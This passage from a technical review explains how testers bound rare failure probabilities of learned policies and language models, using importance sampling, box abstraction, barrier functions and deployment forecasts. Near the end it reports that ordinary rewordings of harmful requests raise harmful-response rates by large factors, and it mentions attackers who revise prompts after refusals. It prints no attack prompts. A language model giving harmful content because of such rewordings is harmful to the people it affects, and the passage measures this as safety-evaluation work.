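Arief and colleagues first tried the method on the two-dimensional problem described earlier, where other methods' estimates were up to 50% too low. They took their 10,000 labelled conditions from one of those methods, a cross-entropy search that had found only one of the two failure regions. The bounds still contained the true value at every setting. They remain valid even when the search is poor, because the boxes require only correct labels and monotonicity.

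In one illustration, the boxes alone produced 64 dominating points, while the network produced the correct two. At the rarest setting, the measured relative error was over 500% with the boxes and about 40% with the network. The upper bound from the boxes was up to 100 times looser. The excess presumably comes from noise in the sampling step, because the region outside the boxes is always smaller than the network's region when both come from the same labelled runs.

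Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) added two more problems with answers they could check in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. In one, failure meant landing outside a five-dimensional ball, which had a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point, so no finite mix of bell curves can have one centered on each. Cross-entropy estimates with up to 75 bell curves were too low, but their small measured errors made them look reliable. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds. The other problem was a ten-step random walk, where the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.

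The car-following simulation was the most realistic test. Using the network instead of the boxes reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42, which cut the search time by a factor of four and the relative error by a factor of three. Arief and colleagues calculate that their method would need 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, while plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

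Those 1,000 runs estimate the probability of the enclosing region with a relative error of about 1%, but U could differ from p by more than that. Plain sampling produced no crashes at any setting, so there was no independent check on the bounds.

The driver was also a fixed formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, rather than a learned policy. It sets acceleration from the car's speed, the gap to the lead car and the difference between their speeds. To check monotonicity, Arief and colleagues plotted crashes against pairs of the lead car's first five actions, holding the others constant. These plots cover 10 of the 105 possible pairs among all 15 actions, and the crash regions in them looked monotone.

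But they describe the whole problem as only close to monotone, so the proof does not strictly apply even to this formula. Monotonicity could fail, for example, if the lead car brakes hard early on, because the car behind would slow down and might then avoid a crash that later braking would otherwise have caused.

### A policy that fails in moderate conditions

A learned policy could violate the assumption much more seriously. Suppose developers train a driving policy on plenty of ordinary traffic and emergencies, but on little in between. Let X be how hard the car in front brakes, again with a standard normal distribution. The policy stops in time when X is below 2, and also when X is between 2.1 and 4, which it treats as an emergency. Between 2 and 2.1 it brakes too late and crashes. It also crashes when X is 4 or more, where stopping in time is impossible.

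The true failure probability is about 0.0049, almost all of it from the narrow band near 2. A tester who makes a safe run at 3.9 and assumes monotonicity will treat everything below 3.9 as safe and report U = 0.000048, about 100 times too low. With τ = 0.0001, the tester would certify a policy that fails 49 times as often as the limit allows. A set of 512 ordinary runs would have included at least one failure 92% of the time.

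The lower bound fails too. If the tester finds a crash at 2.05, monotonicity implies that the policy crashes at every higher value, which gives L = 0.020, four times the true p. With a threshold of 0.01, the tester would wrongly reject the policy.

A crash at 2.05 and a safe run at 3.9 can't both occur if the failure region is monotone, so a tester who finds one such pair has disproved the assumption. Looking for these pairs requires no new runs once the existing ones are labelled. But finding none is weak evidence of monotonicity when each run has many draws. With 15 independent draws per run, the chance that one random run is more extreme than another in every draw is 1 in 32,768, so most pairs can't test the assumption.

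The tester could instead run the policy on random conditions from inside the cleared boxes. If n such runs produce no failures, the total probability of failures in the boxes is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To support a U close to 0.0001, the tester would need about 30,000 of these runs, and the assumption was supposed to make so many runs unnecessary.

So the case for monotonicity has to come from knowledge of the system rather than from tests. An engineer may be able to argue from the equations of a simple controller that harder braking by the vehicle ahead never makes a crash less likely. The same argument seems hard to make about a large trained network without analysing the network itself.

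The boxes also require that the listed conditions fully determine the outcome. If a policy chooses its actions partly at random, one safe run at x doesn't show that x is always safe. For language models, it also isn't clear how to define the ordering, since prompts and responses have no natural scale from mild to extreme.

### What later work has relaxed

Some of the method's other restrictions have been easier to loosen than monotonicity. The original version required samples from a normal distribution. The longer paper by Arief and colleagues extends the theory to most light-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially. It leaves weaker forms of monotonicity to future work and suggests that developers might train a mapping that makes a problem monotone. Someone would then have to show that the mapped problem is monotone.

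Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, tightened the bound by collecting the labelled runs in batches. After each batch, they found the dominating points of the current region and drew the next batch around them, so that the labelled runs clustered near the boundary. In a simulation where one vehicle cut in ahead of the car and another followed close behind, the crash probability was about 0.00002. The original method gave an upper bound of 0.00011. The batched version gave 0.000067 but took about twice the computing time. Only the tighter bound would allow certification at a threshold of 0.0001.

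The driver in that test was again a simple controller, but Arief and colleagues also tested a trained network that recognises traffic signs. They added random noise to each pixel of images the network had classified correctly, and estimated that it misclassified about two in a million of the noisy images. The upper bounds were about 14 times that estimate with the original method and 9.5 times with batches.

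This is weak evidence that the bounds are safe for learned systems. Monotonicity would mean that pushing a pixel further in the dangerous direction never corrects a mistake, and there is no obvious reason an image classifier should behave that way. The search for dominating points was also incomplete. The guarantee requires all of them, but Arief and colleagues stopped the search after 72 hours with 100 points, knowing there were far more. Plain sampling found one error in 100,000 images, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.000047. Both of their bounds are lower than that, so the sampling result can't confirm that either one is above the true rate.

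They also offer a version that drops the enclosing step and estimates p directly. In the driving test, its estimate was within about 1% of the reference value. They argue this version is more useful for comparing two similar cars, since the safer car could easily have the looser upper bound. But without the enclosing step, it is an ordinary importance-sampling estimate and could miss a failure region, as any such estimate could.

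The tester can instead assume that small changes in conditions have limited effects. Suppose a safety score, such as the smallest gap between two cars, changes by at most two metres per unit of the largest change in any input. If a run ends with one metre to spare, every condition within half a unit on all inputs is also safe. The tester can divide the conditions into cubes, run the policy at the centre of each, and split any cube not yet known to be entirely safe or entirely failing. The failure probability is then at least the total probability of the cubes known to fail and at most one minus that of the cubes known to be safe.

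This assumption permits failures in moderate conditions, so it suits learned policies better than monotonicity does. But the tester must know the limit on how fast the score can change, and the number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. According to Bousquet, the gap between the bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)) for n runs and d inputs, and no method that relies on the same assumptions can do better in general. With 15 inputs, halving the gap takes about 16,000 times as many runs. Bousquet knew of only one application, a toy problem with a single input and a failure probability of around 0.001.

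Another approach reviewed by Bousquet doesn't require the failure region to have a particular shape. The tester builds a surrogate, an approximation of the simulator that takes less compute, and compares its safety scores with the real ones on n fresh runs, then lowers all of the surrogate's scores by its largest overestimate on those runs. The adjusted surrogate can still overestimate safety for some conditions, and the theorem limits their total probability to (C/n) ln(n/δ), where C is a constant below 6. With C close to 6, reducing this limit to 0.0001 would take about a million runs, far more than counting failures would need.

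According to Bousquet's review, the only known upper bounds that hold with certainty rely on geometric conditions such as monotonicity or limited rates of change. Developers who can't justify such a condition for a trained policy still have to count failures over repeated runs. GS and colleagues, for example, use the Clopper-Pearson bound and reset the simulator to a fresh random state before every run to keep the runs independent.

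## Bounds computed from a model of the policy and its environment

A tester who has the policy's weights and the equations of its environment can calculate bounds on p without any test runs. The bounds are sound because the calculation accounts for everything that could happen, and they can cover every starting state in a region at once. The calculation also makes no assumption about the shape of the failure region. But the amount of computation grows so quickly with the number of variables and time steps that most published examples are toy problems, such as balancing a pole.

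### Grouping states into boxes

A state consists of the values needed to predict what the system does next, such as a pole's angle and speed. These values vary continuously, so there are too many states to check separately. Abstraction groups states into boxes, each covering a range for every variable, and computes what could happen from any state in a box.

Suppose a cart falls off its track at 10 metres. The policy pushes the cart 1.7 metres to the right if it is below 7 metres, and 1.7 metres to the left otherwise. With probability 0.2, a fault repeats the push. The tester wants to bound the probability that a cart starting between 6 and 8 metres falls off in one step.

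From 7 metres or more, the cart moves left and can't fall. If it starts between 6 and 7 metres, one push takes it to between 7.7 and 8.7 metres, and two pushes take it to between 9.4 and 10.4 metres, a range that is partly off the track. In the worst case, the cart falls whenever the fault occurs, so U for the box is 0.2. In the best case, it never falls, so L is 0.

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. For starts between 6 and 6.5 metres, two pushes reach at most 9.9 metres, so U is 0. For starts between 6.75 and 7 metres, two pushes always end beyond 10 metres, so L and U are both 0.2. Only the starts between 6.5 and 6.75 metres still need splitting.

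Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, automated this calculation for neural-network policies. Their program, MOSAIC, needs the network, the equations of the environment and the probability of each fault. It works as follows:

1. The program covers the starting states with boxes.
2. It finds the action that the network takes in each box. To do this, it passes the box's ranges through the network layer by layer, which gives limits on the output. If the limits allow more than one action, it cuts the box in half and tries again.
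3. For each action and each possible fault, it calculates a new box that contains every state the system could reach.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of time steps. Any box that contains a failing state counts as a failure.
5. It then works backwards from the last step. It averages each box's failure probability over the possible faults, and if a box has several parts, it uses the part with the highest probability.

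The result is an upper bound for every starting state in a box, and therefore for any distribution of starting states within it. To compute a lower bound, the program would instead have to use the part with the lowest probability and count a box as a failure only if every state in it fails. Bacci and Parker left lower bounds to future work.

MOSAIC was tested on two standard exercises, with a 0.2 probability that each action happened twice. One policy balanced a pendulum, which has two variables, and the other balanced a pole on a moving cart, which has four. MOSAIC could analyze up to seven time steps ahead. For the pendulum, it built about 160,000 boxes, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting the starting boxes with high bounds, and took roughly 50 minutes on a desktop computer. For the cart, it built about 75,000 boxes and took about 30 minutes.

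U was exactly 0 for part of the pendulum's starting region, which no number of test runs could show. But seven steps is a very short time for these policies, which were trained on episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

### Policies that choose at random

Many trained policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state and can vary widely within one box. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) therefore calculate a range of probabilities for each action in each box and assume the least favourable values. If a range is wider than a chosen limit, the program splits the box. It can also use octagons instead of rectangles, because octagons fit some groups of states more closely.

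In one test, a policy controlled a car behind another that drove at a steady 28 metres per second. A run failed if the policy's car caught up with the one in front. These are four of the bounds for the first seven steps:

| Shape | Widest range allowed | Reuses earlier boxes | U | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 |
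| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |

All four bounds are valid, so the tester can use the lowest. The others are up to 20 times higher only because the program grouped the states more crudely. In another test, a policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. Octagons gave U = 0, which proves the policy never fails in that time, while rectangles with reused boxes gave U = 0.63.

About 95 runs without a failure from one starting state would also give U = 0.031, at 95% confidence, and would probably take far less than 152 minutes. But that bound would apply only to that starting state, whereas the calculated bound applies to every starting state in the region.

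The driving test also shows that a short horizon can miss failures that happen later. The policy's car may start 3 metres behind the other at 32 metres per second, and it can slow down by only 1 metre per second each second. The gap would have to shrink by 8 metres before the cars' speeds matched, so the policy's car will catch up whatever the policy does. The bound of 0.031 is still correct because it covers only seven steps, which is too short a time for the car to catch up.

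### Barrier functions

A barrier function lets the tester check a single step instead of following boxes through many steps. It gives each state a danger score, B. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, set out the usual conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 at every failing state.
- From any state that hasn't failed, the average value of B after one step is no higher than its present value.

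If all three hold, the probability of ever failing is at most the value of B at the start.

To see why, imagine a huge number of runs from the same start, and stop each run if it fails. The average of B over all the runs never rises, so it stays at or below its starting value. Each failed run adds at least 1 to the total, and every other run adds at least 0. The share of runs that have failed therefore can't exceed the average of B. In symbols, for a start x₀ and any number of steps n,

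P(failure within n steps) ≤ E[B(xₙ)] ≤ B(x₀).

A supermartingale is a quantity whose average never rises. The betting score described earlier has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching 20 when the policy is unsafe, by the same argument.

Suppose a number x starts at 0 and at each step goes up by 1 with probability 0.4 or down by 1 with probability 0.6. The system fails if x ever reaches 10. Let B(x) = 1.2^(x − 10), which is 1 at x = 10 and positive everywhere else. A step up multiplies B by 1.2 and a step down divides it by 1.2, so the average factor is 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6/1.2 = 0.98. B falls by 2% a step on average, so the conditions hold. The upper bound is U = B(0) = 1.2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.16.

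With 1.6 in place of 1.2, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6/1.6 = 1.015. B now rises on average, and its starting value, 1.6⁻¹⁰ or about 0.009, turns out to be a lower bound. Other choices give these results:

| Function | Average change in one step | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2^(x − 10) | −2% | U = 0.16 |
| 1.4^(x − 10) | −1.1% | U = 0.035 |
| 1.5^(x − 10) | none | exactly p, 0.017 |
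| 1.6^(x − 10) | +1.5% | L = 0.009 |
| 2^(x − 10) | +10% | L = 0.001 |

These bounds cover unlimited time. Simulation can't establish such bounds as directly, because a run that hasn't failed when the simulation stops might still fail later.

### Reversing the inequality

A function that rises on average doesn't always give a lower bound. For the same random walk, the function 10 − x is 0 at x = 10 and rises by 0.2 a step on average because x tends to fall. But its starting value is 10, which can't be a lower bound on a probability. The average rises because the function grows without limit on runs that move away from failure.

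Limiting the function's size is not enough either. A constant function of 0.5 never falls on average and never exceeds 1, but it would wrongly imply that every system fails at least half the time, because runs that never fail keep the value 0.5 forever.

The function 1.6^(x − 10) avoids both problems. It can't exceed 1 before or at failure, and it shrinks towards zero in runs that never fail, because x keeps drifting lower. In the long run, therefore, only failed runs contribute to the average, and each contributes exactly 1. Since the average is at least 0.009, at least 0.9% of runs must fail.

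*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general rule. The function must stay between 0 and 1 and, from any state that hasn't failed, grow on average by at least a fixed percentage per step. Suppose the growth is 1.5% and the starting value is 0.009. Runs that survive for n steps can contribute at most 1/1.015ⁿ to that value, an amount that becomes negligible as n grows, so failures must account for the rest. The constant function breaks this rule because it doesn't grow.

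As printed, the theorem also requires the function to be lower at every failing state than at every starting state. No function can satisfy both this condition and the others. The argument works without this condition, so it is probably a misprint.

Keeping the function between 0 and 1 is a serious restriction when the variables can take any value, because polynomials, which are convenient for computer searches, are then unbounded unless they are constant. Xue and colleagues let the function fall without limit. They require it to be at most 0 at safe states and at most 1 at failing ones, and add one condition for runs that fail early.

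For example, suppose the function starts at −1 and rises by at least 0.15 a step on average, and the tester wants a bound for ten steps. If every run continued for ten steps, the average would reach at least 0.5. A run that fails early stops rising, so the tester adds the rises it missed to its final value. The further condition keeps this adjusted value at or below 1. Surviving runs finish at 0 or below, so the average can reach 0.5 only if at least half of the runs fail.

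More generally, let v be the function, and let its average after one step be at least αv + β, where α is not negative. The lower bound for N steps is then

L = α^N v(x₀) + β(1 + α + … + α^(N−1)).

Setting α = 1, β = 0.15, N = 10 and v(x₀) = −1 gives the 0.5 in the example. The proof adapts an argument from Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*. In principle, a tester could calculate the exact failure probability by working backwards from the last step. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable function bounds the exact probability at every stage of this calculation.

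Xue and colleagues try their condition on two small systems. They bound the probability of safety, so their names for the upper and lower bounds are the reverse of those used here. In the first system, a number starts at −0.9 and changes at each step by a random amount between −1 and 1. The system fails if the number rises above zero within ten steps. The simulated value of p is 0.521, and the best lower bound is 0.486, obtained with a polynomial of degree 14. With degree 8 and the same settings, the bound is 0.001.

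The second system uses predator-prey equations over 50 steps, but the starting populations are negative, so it is purely a mathematical exercise. Simulation gives p = 0.186. The new condition gives L = 0.180, and an earlier condition for bounded functions gives L = 0.056 with polynomials of the same degree.

Both lower bounds are close to p, but neither failure is rare. Failure is rarer in the third example, where a continuously changing quantity has to reach a target without leaving a safe region. The best lower bound on the probability of success is 0.995, so U is 0.005. A simulation of a million runs gave a success rate of 1. If none of those runs failed, counting gives U = 0.000003 at 95% confidence, more than 1,000 times lower.

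### Searching for a barrier function

A little algebra produces a good barrier function for the random walk, but in most systems a computer has to search for one. The tester chooses a form, such as polynomials of degree 6, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. The solver proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. If the search fails or the bound is too loose, the tester tries a higher degree, which takes more computation.

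Oumer and colleagues give an example with a single variable, x. At each step x halves, and a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.05 changes it slightly. It starts between 2 and 2.3 and fails if it lands between 1.6 and 1.9. Polynomials of degree 3, 6 and 10 give these results:

| Degree | U |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.994 |
| 6 | 0.892 |
| 10 | 0.611 |

The true failure probability is about 10⁻¹⁹. After one step, x should be between 1 and 1.15, so the system can fail on that step only if the disturbance is at least nine standard deviations above its mean. Later steps would need even larger disturbances. The best of these bounds is more than 10¹⁸ times too high because a useful bound would require the function to be at least 1 between 1.6 and 1.9 but close to zero on either side, and low-degree polynomials can't change that sharply.

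Oumer and colleagues offer two ways to make the search easier. One uses several simple functions together in place of a single complicated one. The other lets the function rise a little at each step, provided that it doesn't rise on average over every k steps, but this makes the formula for the bound less favourable. In the version that Zhi and colleagues use, the bound is U = kB(x₀) + k(k − 1)c/2, where c is the largest average rise in one step. With k = 2, the bound is more than twice the starting value of B whenever c is above zero.

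A neural network can represent functions that low-degree polynomials can't, so Zhi and colleagues train one to serve as the barrier function. Their program, UniQQ, first tries to prove that the policy never fails. If that doesn't work, it looks for upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure over unlimited time. If those are too loose to be useful, it looks for bounds over a fixed number of steps.

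To find each function, UniQQ trains a network on a grid of states and penalises it wherever it breaks a condition. To check whether the conditions hold everywhere, UniQQ then tries to prove the one-step condition at each grid point with a margin. The required margin depends on the grid spacing and on how quickly the policy, the environment and the barrier function can change between neighbouring points. Any state that fails the check goes into the next round of training.

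Zhi and colleagues also simulate the policy during training and penalise the network when its bound is far from the simulated failure rate. This made some bounds up to 47.5% tighter. A poor simulation can make the bound looser but can't make it wrong, because the program still has to prove that the finished function meets every condition.

UniQQ was tested on four standard control problems, including the pendulum and the pole on a cart, with random noise added to what each policy observed. Simulations found no failures in any policy that the program proved never fails, as they should if the method is correct. However, the problems are about as small as those that Bacci and Parker used in 2020.

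Checking a candidate function can take much longer than finding it. Oumer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers found functions in about two minutes, then tried for up to six hours to verify them before giving up.

### When the environment is learned too

Developers often don't have equations for the environment. They can train a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action, but its predictions may be wrong. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so its predictions include a measure of uncertainty. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) calculates bounds for policies whose environment is modeled by such a network.

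The policies steered a small object around obstacles to a goal, on three courses. The state had four variables, two for position and two for velocity. Wicker and colleagues divided the states into boxes and worked backwards from the goal for 50 steps to find the lowest possible chance of arriving safely from each box. They did this for ordinary learned policies, and then for new policies that chose whichever action gave the best guaranteed result. Restated as failure probabilities, the results were:

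| Course | Policy | Failure rate in simulation | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | learned | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 1 | built for the guarantee | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 2 | learned | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 2 | built for the guarantee | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Zigzag | learned | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Zigzag | built for the guarantee | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the bounds are averages over every box, including boxes the simulated runs may never visit. The gap between the columns therefore overstates or understates how loose the bounds are for any particular starting state.

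The averages also hide large differences between boxes. For the learned policy on the zigzag course, the method gave a bound below 1 for only 19% of the boxes and no information about the other 81%. The guaranteed success rate averaged 19% over all the boxes, so it must have averaged about 98% over the boxes with a bound below 1. A developer could use those results if the policy always started in one of those boxes.

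Building the policy to strengthen the guarantee improved both the bounds and the simulated results. This is an advantage over methods that only test finished policies, since a developer who can calculate a bound can also train the policy to lower it. The calculation takes a lot of computation, though. Wicker and colleagues needed six hours on 90 logical processor cores to certify a policy, and eight hours to build one.

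Some of the looseness comes from limited computation. In a separate test, the average U was 0.19 with a one-layer environment model, 0.24 with two layers and 0.38 with three. With more samples of the model's weights and 1.5 times the running time, the three-layer average fell to 0.13.

A lower U can also result from overconfidence about the environment. When Wicker and colleagues fitted the environment model for the first course by a different method, the learned policy's average U fell from 0.79 to 0.60, but the new method tends to understate uncertainty, which may explain the drop. Each bound is valid only for the environment model used to compute it.

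### Long runs and large systems

Noise makes it hard to find a useful function whose average never rises. Testers often settle for one that may rise by up to a small amount, c, at each step. If B is at least 1 at every failure, the bound for T steps becomes

U = B(x₀) + cT.

Suppose B(x₀) is 0.00001 and c is 0.000001. With a threshold of τ = 0.0001, the tester can certify the policy for fewer than 90 steps. If the policy acts ten times a second, that is less than nine seconds of operation.

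U should increase somewhat with the length of the run, because a longer run gives the policy more chances to fail. But c has to be at least as large as the largest average rise from any state, and the formula adds c at every step. If the policy rarely visits the dangerous states, U grows much faster than the true failure probability. Abstraction has a similar problem, because each new box has to contain everything that could follow from the last one, so the boxes include more and more states that the policy can't reach.

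The number of variables is an even harder limit. Dividing each of four variables into 100 ranges gives 100 million boxes, and doing the same with 12 variables gives 10²⁴. Clever splitting reduces these numbers, but recent work on sound bounds still uses very small systems. The examples from Xue and colleagues have one or two variables, and those from Chen and colleagues have one.

Counting, by contrast, needs about 3/τ failure-free runs however many variables the system has, but a threshold ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. A proof doesn't automatically take more work when τ is lower, and a proof that failure is impossible covers every threshold. Proofs are therefore most attractive for small controllers that must almost never fail, provided that the equations of the environment are reliable.

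*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) handles a simulated drone race with 12 variables, but it uses samples where the other methods use proof. The method draws pairs of nearby starting states, applies the same controls to both, and records the largest resulting distance between them. It treats a start as safe only if its simulated run stays at least a corresponding margin away from failure. This gives a confidence bound on how often the method wrongly marks a start as safe. By the paper's formula, a limit of 0.0001 at 95% confidence takes about 80,000 samples for a single measured distance, more than the 29,956 failure-free runs that counting requires.

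The drone's software can also extend the certified region during flight. It samples starting states from a ball centred on the point on the region's edge nearest the drone's current state. If any of them fail, the software shrinks the ball to exclude the failures and draws a new sample. It accepts the first ball whose sample contains no failures. This again repeats a test until it passes, and Smith and colleagues give the guarantee only for the final sample, leaving the whole procedure to future work. If the software allows at most M attempts, dividing the permitted error probability by M would restore the guarantee.

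## When a valid bound does not carry over to use

A bound on p applies to a single run under the tester's chosen conditions and failure labels. Users run the policy far more often than any tester does, phrase requests in their own way, and drive on roads that no simulator copies exactly. These differences can make a correct bound useless, and they often affect U and L by very different amounts.

### From one run to many

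If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a language model answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. The expected number of failures is one a day, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, because some days have several failures and others have none. Angell and colleagues use the same example but treat the expected number of failures as equal to the probability of at least one, which is roughly right only when the expected number is far below 1.

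Testers can put U or L into the formula in place of p. With U = 10⁻⁷, the chance of a failure is at most 9.5% over one day and at most 95% over a 30-day month. To keep the chance of any failure in a day below 5%, p has to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Showing this by counting takes about 58 million failure-free runs, or 58 days' worth of queries. The ratio is the same for any large n, so a counting test that meets this 5% target must be about 58 times as long as the use it covers.

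Independence is a strong assumption, because failures often share a cause. Fog may cause errors in every car in a city on the same morning, and thousands of people may copy the same prompt from a website. Even without independence, the expected number of failures in n runs is np, so the chance of at least one can't exceed np. If U is an upper bound on p, then nU is an upper bound on that chance.

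The lower bound for the whole day does depend on whether the runs fail independently. If all million runs succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one failure is p, the same as for a single run. A tester who can't justify independence can therefore claim only L as the lower bound on that chance, although the expected number of failures is still at least nL.

### Rewording a query

A bound for one prompt may not hold when the same request is worded differently. Angell and colleagues had a language model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. They asked for ordinary paraphrases, not wordings designed to get past safeguards. They then used importance sampling to estimate how often each version produced a harmful response.

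The table shows their estimates for two requests, one for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender and one for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
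| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

The largest measured increase is a factor of 300 million, for a rewording that asks for ways to "belittle" someone. The true increase may be much smaller, because importance sampling may have underestimated the probabilities for the original wordings.

The high estimates are easier to check. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary responses to the original and 100 to its worst rewording. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the originals produced at least one harmful response, compared with 61% of the rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These were fresh samples, so the difference can't come from picking rewordings whose estimates were high by chance.

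Some of the rewordings also softened the request. One person wanted to "trick" a shop into a refund, but the reworded request was for help to "proceed legally". A model that helps with the milder version hasn't necessarily become less safe. But real users vary their wording too, so a tester has to allow for these changes.

The effect on the two bounds is very unequal. Suppose one wording accounts for a share w of all the times people make a request, and the tester knows nothing about the other wordings. For the request as a whole, the bounds become

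upper bound = wU + (1 − w), lower bound = wL.

If w is 4% and the tester has proved that this wording fails with probability at most 10⁻¹¹, the upper bound for the request is 0.96, which is too high to accept the model at any reasonable threshold. If the tester has instead proved that the wording fails with probability at least 0.28, the lower bound for the request is 0.011, which is enough to reject the model at τ = 0.001.

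### Forecasting the worst query

Developers can't test every query that users will send, but they may be able to predict how bad the worst one will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by extrapolating from the worst queries in a small test:

1. The developer draws some queries at random and estimates the failure probability of each.
2. The developer takes the ten highest probabilities and fits a curve to show how the maximum grows with the number of queries.
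3. The developer extends the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that −log Q(n) is proportional to n⁻ᵏ, where the developer fits the constant k.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, it will be about −2.7 for one query in 10,000 and −1.8 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore a failure probability of about 0.017.

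Jones and colleagues tested this on four models from Anthropic, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A 95% upper bound can be too low at most 5% of the time, so the forecast is not such a bound, and it is not a guaranteed lower bound either.

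Most of these tests also measured something narrower than harm. To save computation, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions. This is a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, but the model could give the same instructions in many other words, so even a perfect forecast of this number could greatly understate the risk. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full responses and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts in that experiment were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 or less.

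Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast from their importance-sampling estimates. If F(x) is the share of test queries with a failure probability of at most x, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds x is 1 − F(x)ⁿ. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst of the others, and the predictions were close. But they split the queries at random, so nearly every original request probably had rewordings in both groups, and the result tests the forecast on new wordings more than on new requests.

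Both forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may start using it in new settings. Their experiments covered forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, but popular models answer billions of queries a day.

### The time to a first unsafe response

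Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study how many times a user can send the same prompt before the model gives an unsafe response. Their paper, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, gives a guarantee rather than a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. The paper's method computes a number N for each prompt. For a new prompt drawn at random, the first unsafe response should come on attempt N or later with probability at least 90%.

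A longer time to failure means a lower risk, so this lower bound on the time gives an upper bound on the risk. It could support certifying a policy, but not rejecting one.

The developer trains a model to predict the waiting time from the prompt alone. These predictions may be poor, so the developer checks them on fresh prompts and adjusts them until an estimated 10% or less of prompts fail earlier than predicted. Because sampling every prompt until it fails could take millions of responses, the developer samples only some of the prompts, chosen at random with known probabilities, stops sampling each one at a preset limit, and weights the results to represent the rest.

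The guarantee doesn't require successive responses to be independent, so it can cover an attacker who revises a prompt after each refusal, as long as the calibration runs follow the same process. The prompts must still be independent draws from the distribution in use.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having a small Llama model complete 99,442 half-finished sentences and a classifier label the toxic completions. The test used about 30 million responses in total. Close to 90% of prompts lasted at least N attempts without a toxic completion at every sampling budget they tried.

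But the 90% is an average over prompts, and the early failures may all come from one kind of prompt. Davidov and colleagues warn that developers can't pick out the prompts with the highest N and expect the same 90% to apply to them.

The theorem also subtracts a margin for limited calibration data. With the roughly 19,900 calibration prompts in this experiment and δ = 0.05, the margin is at least three percentage points, so a 90% target gives a guarantee of at most 87%. A developer who wanted 99.9% instead would need more than 20 million calibration prompts just to reduce the margin to 0.1 percentage points. The method can show that a typical prompt is safe for many attempts, but it needs a very large number of calibration prompts to show that very few prompts are dangerous.

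### Errors by the judge

Most of these results depend on an automatic judge, which may miss some failures and flag some harmless responses. Let m be the share of failures it misses and f the share of harmless responses it flags. The probability that it flags a run is then

r = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

The last term can't be negative, so p is at most r/(1 − m). A tester who has an upper bound on r must therefore divide it by 1 − m to get U. If the judge misses half of all failures, U is twice the bound on r.

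The lower bound on p is smallest when the judge misses no failures, so p is at least (r − f)/(1 − f). If the lower bound on r is no higher than f, false alarms could explain every flag, and L is zero.

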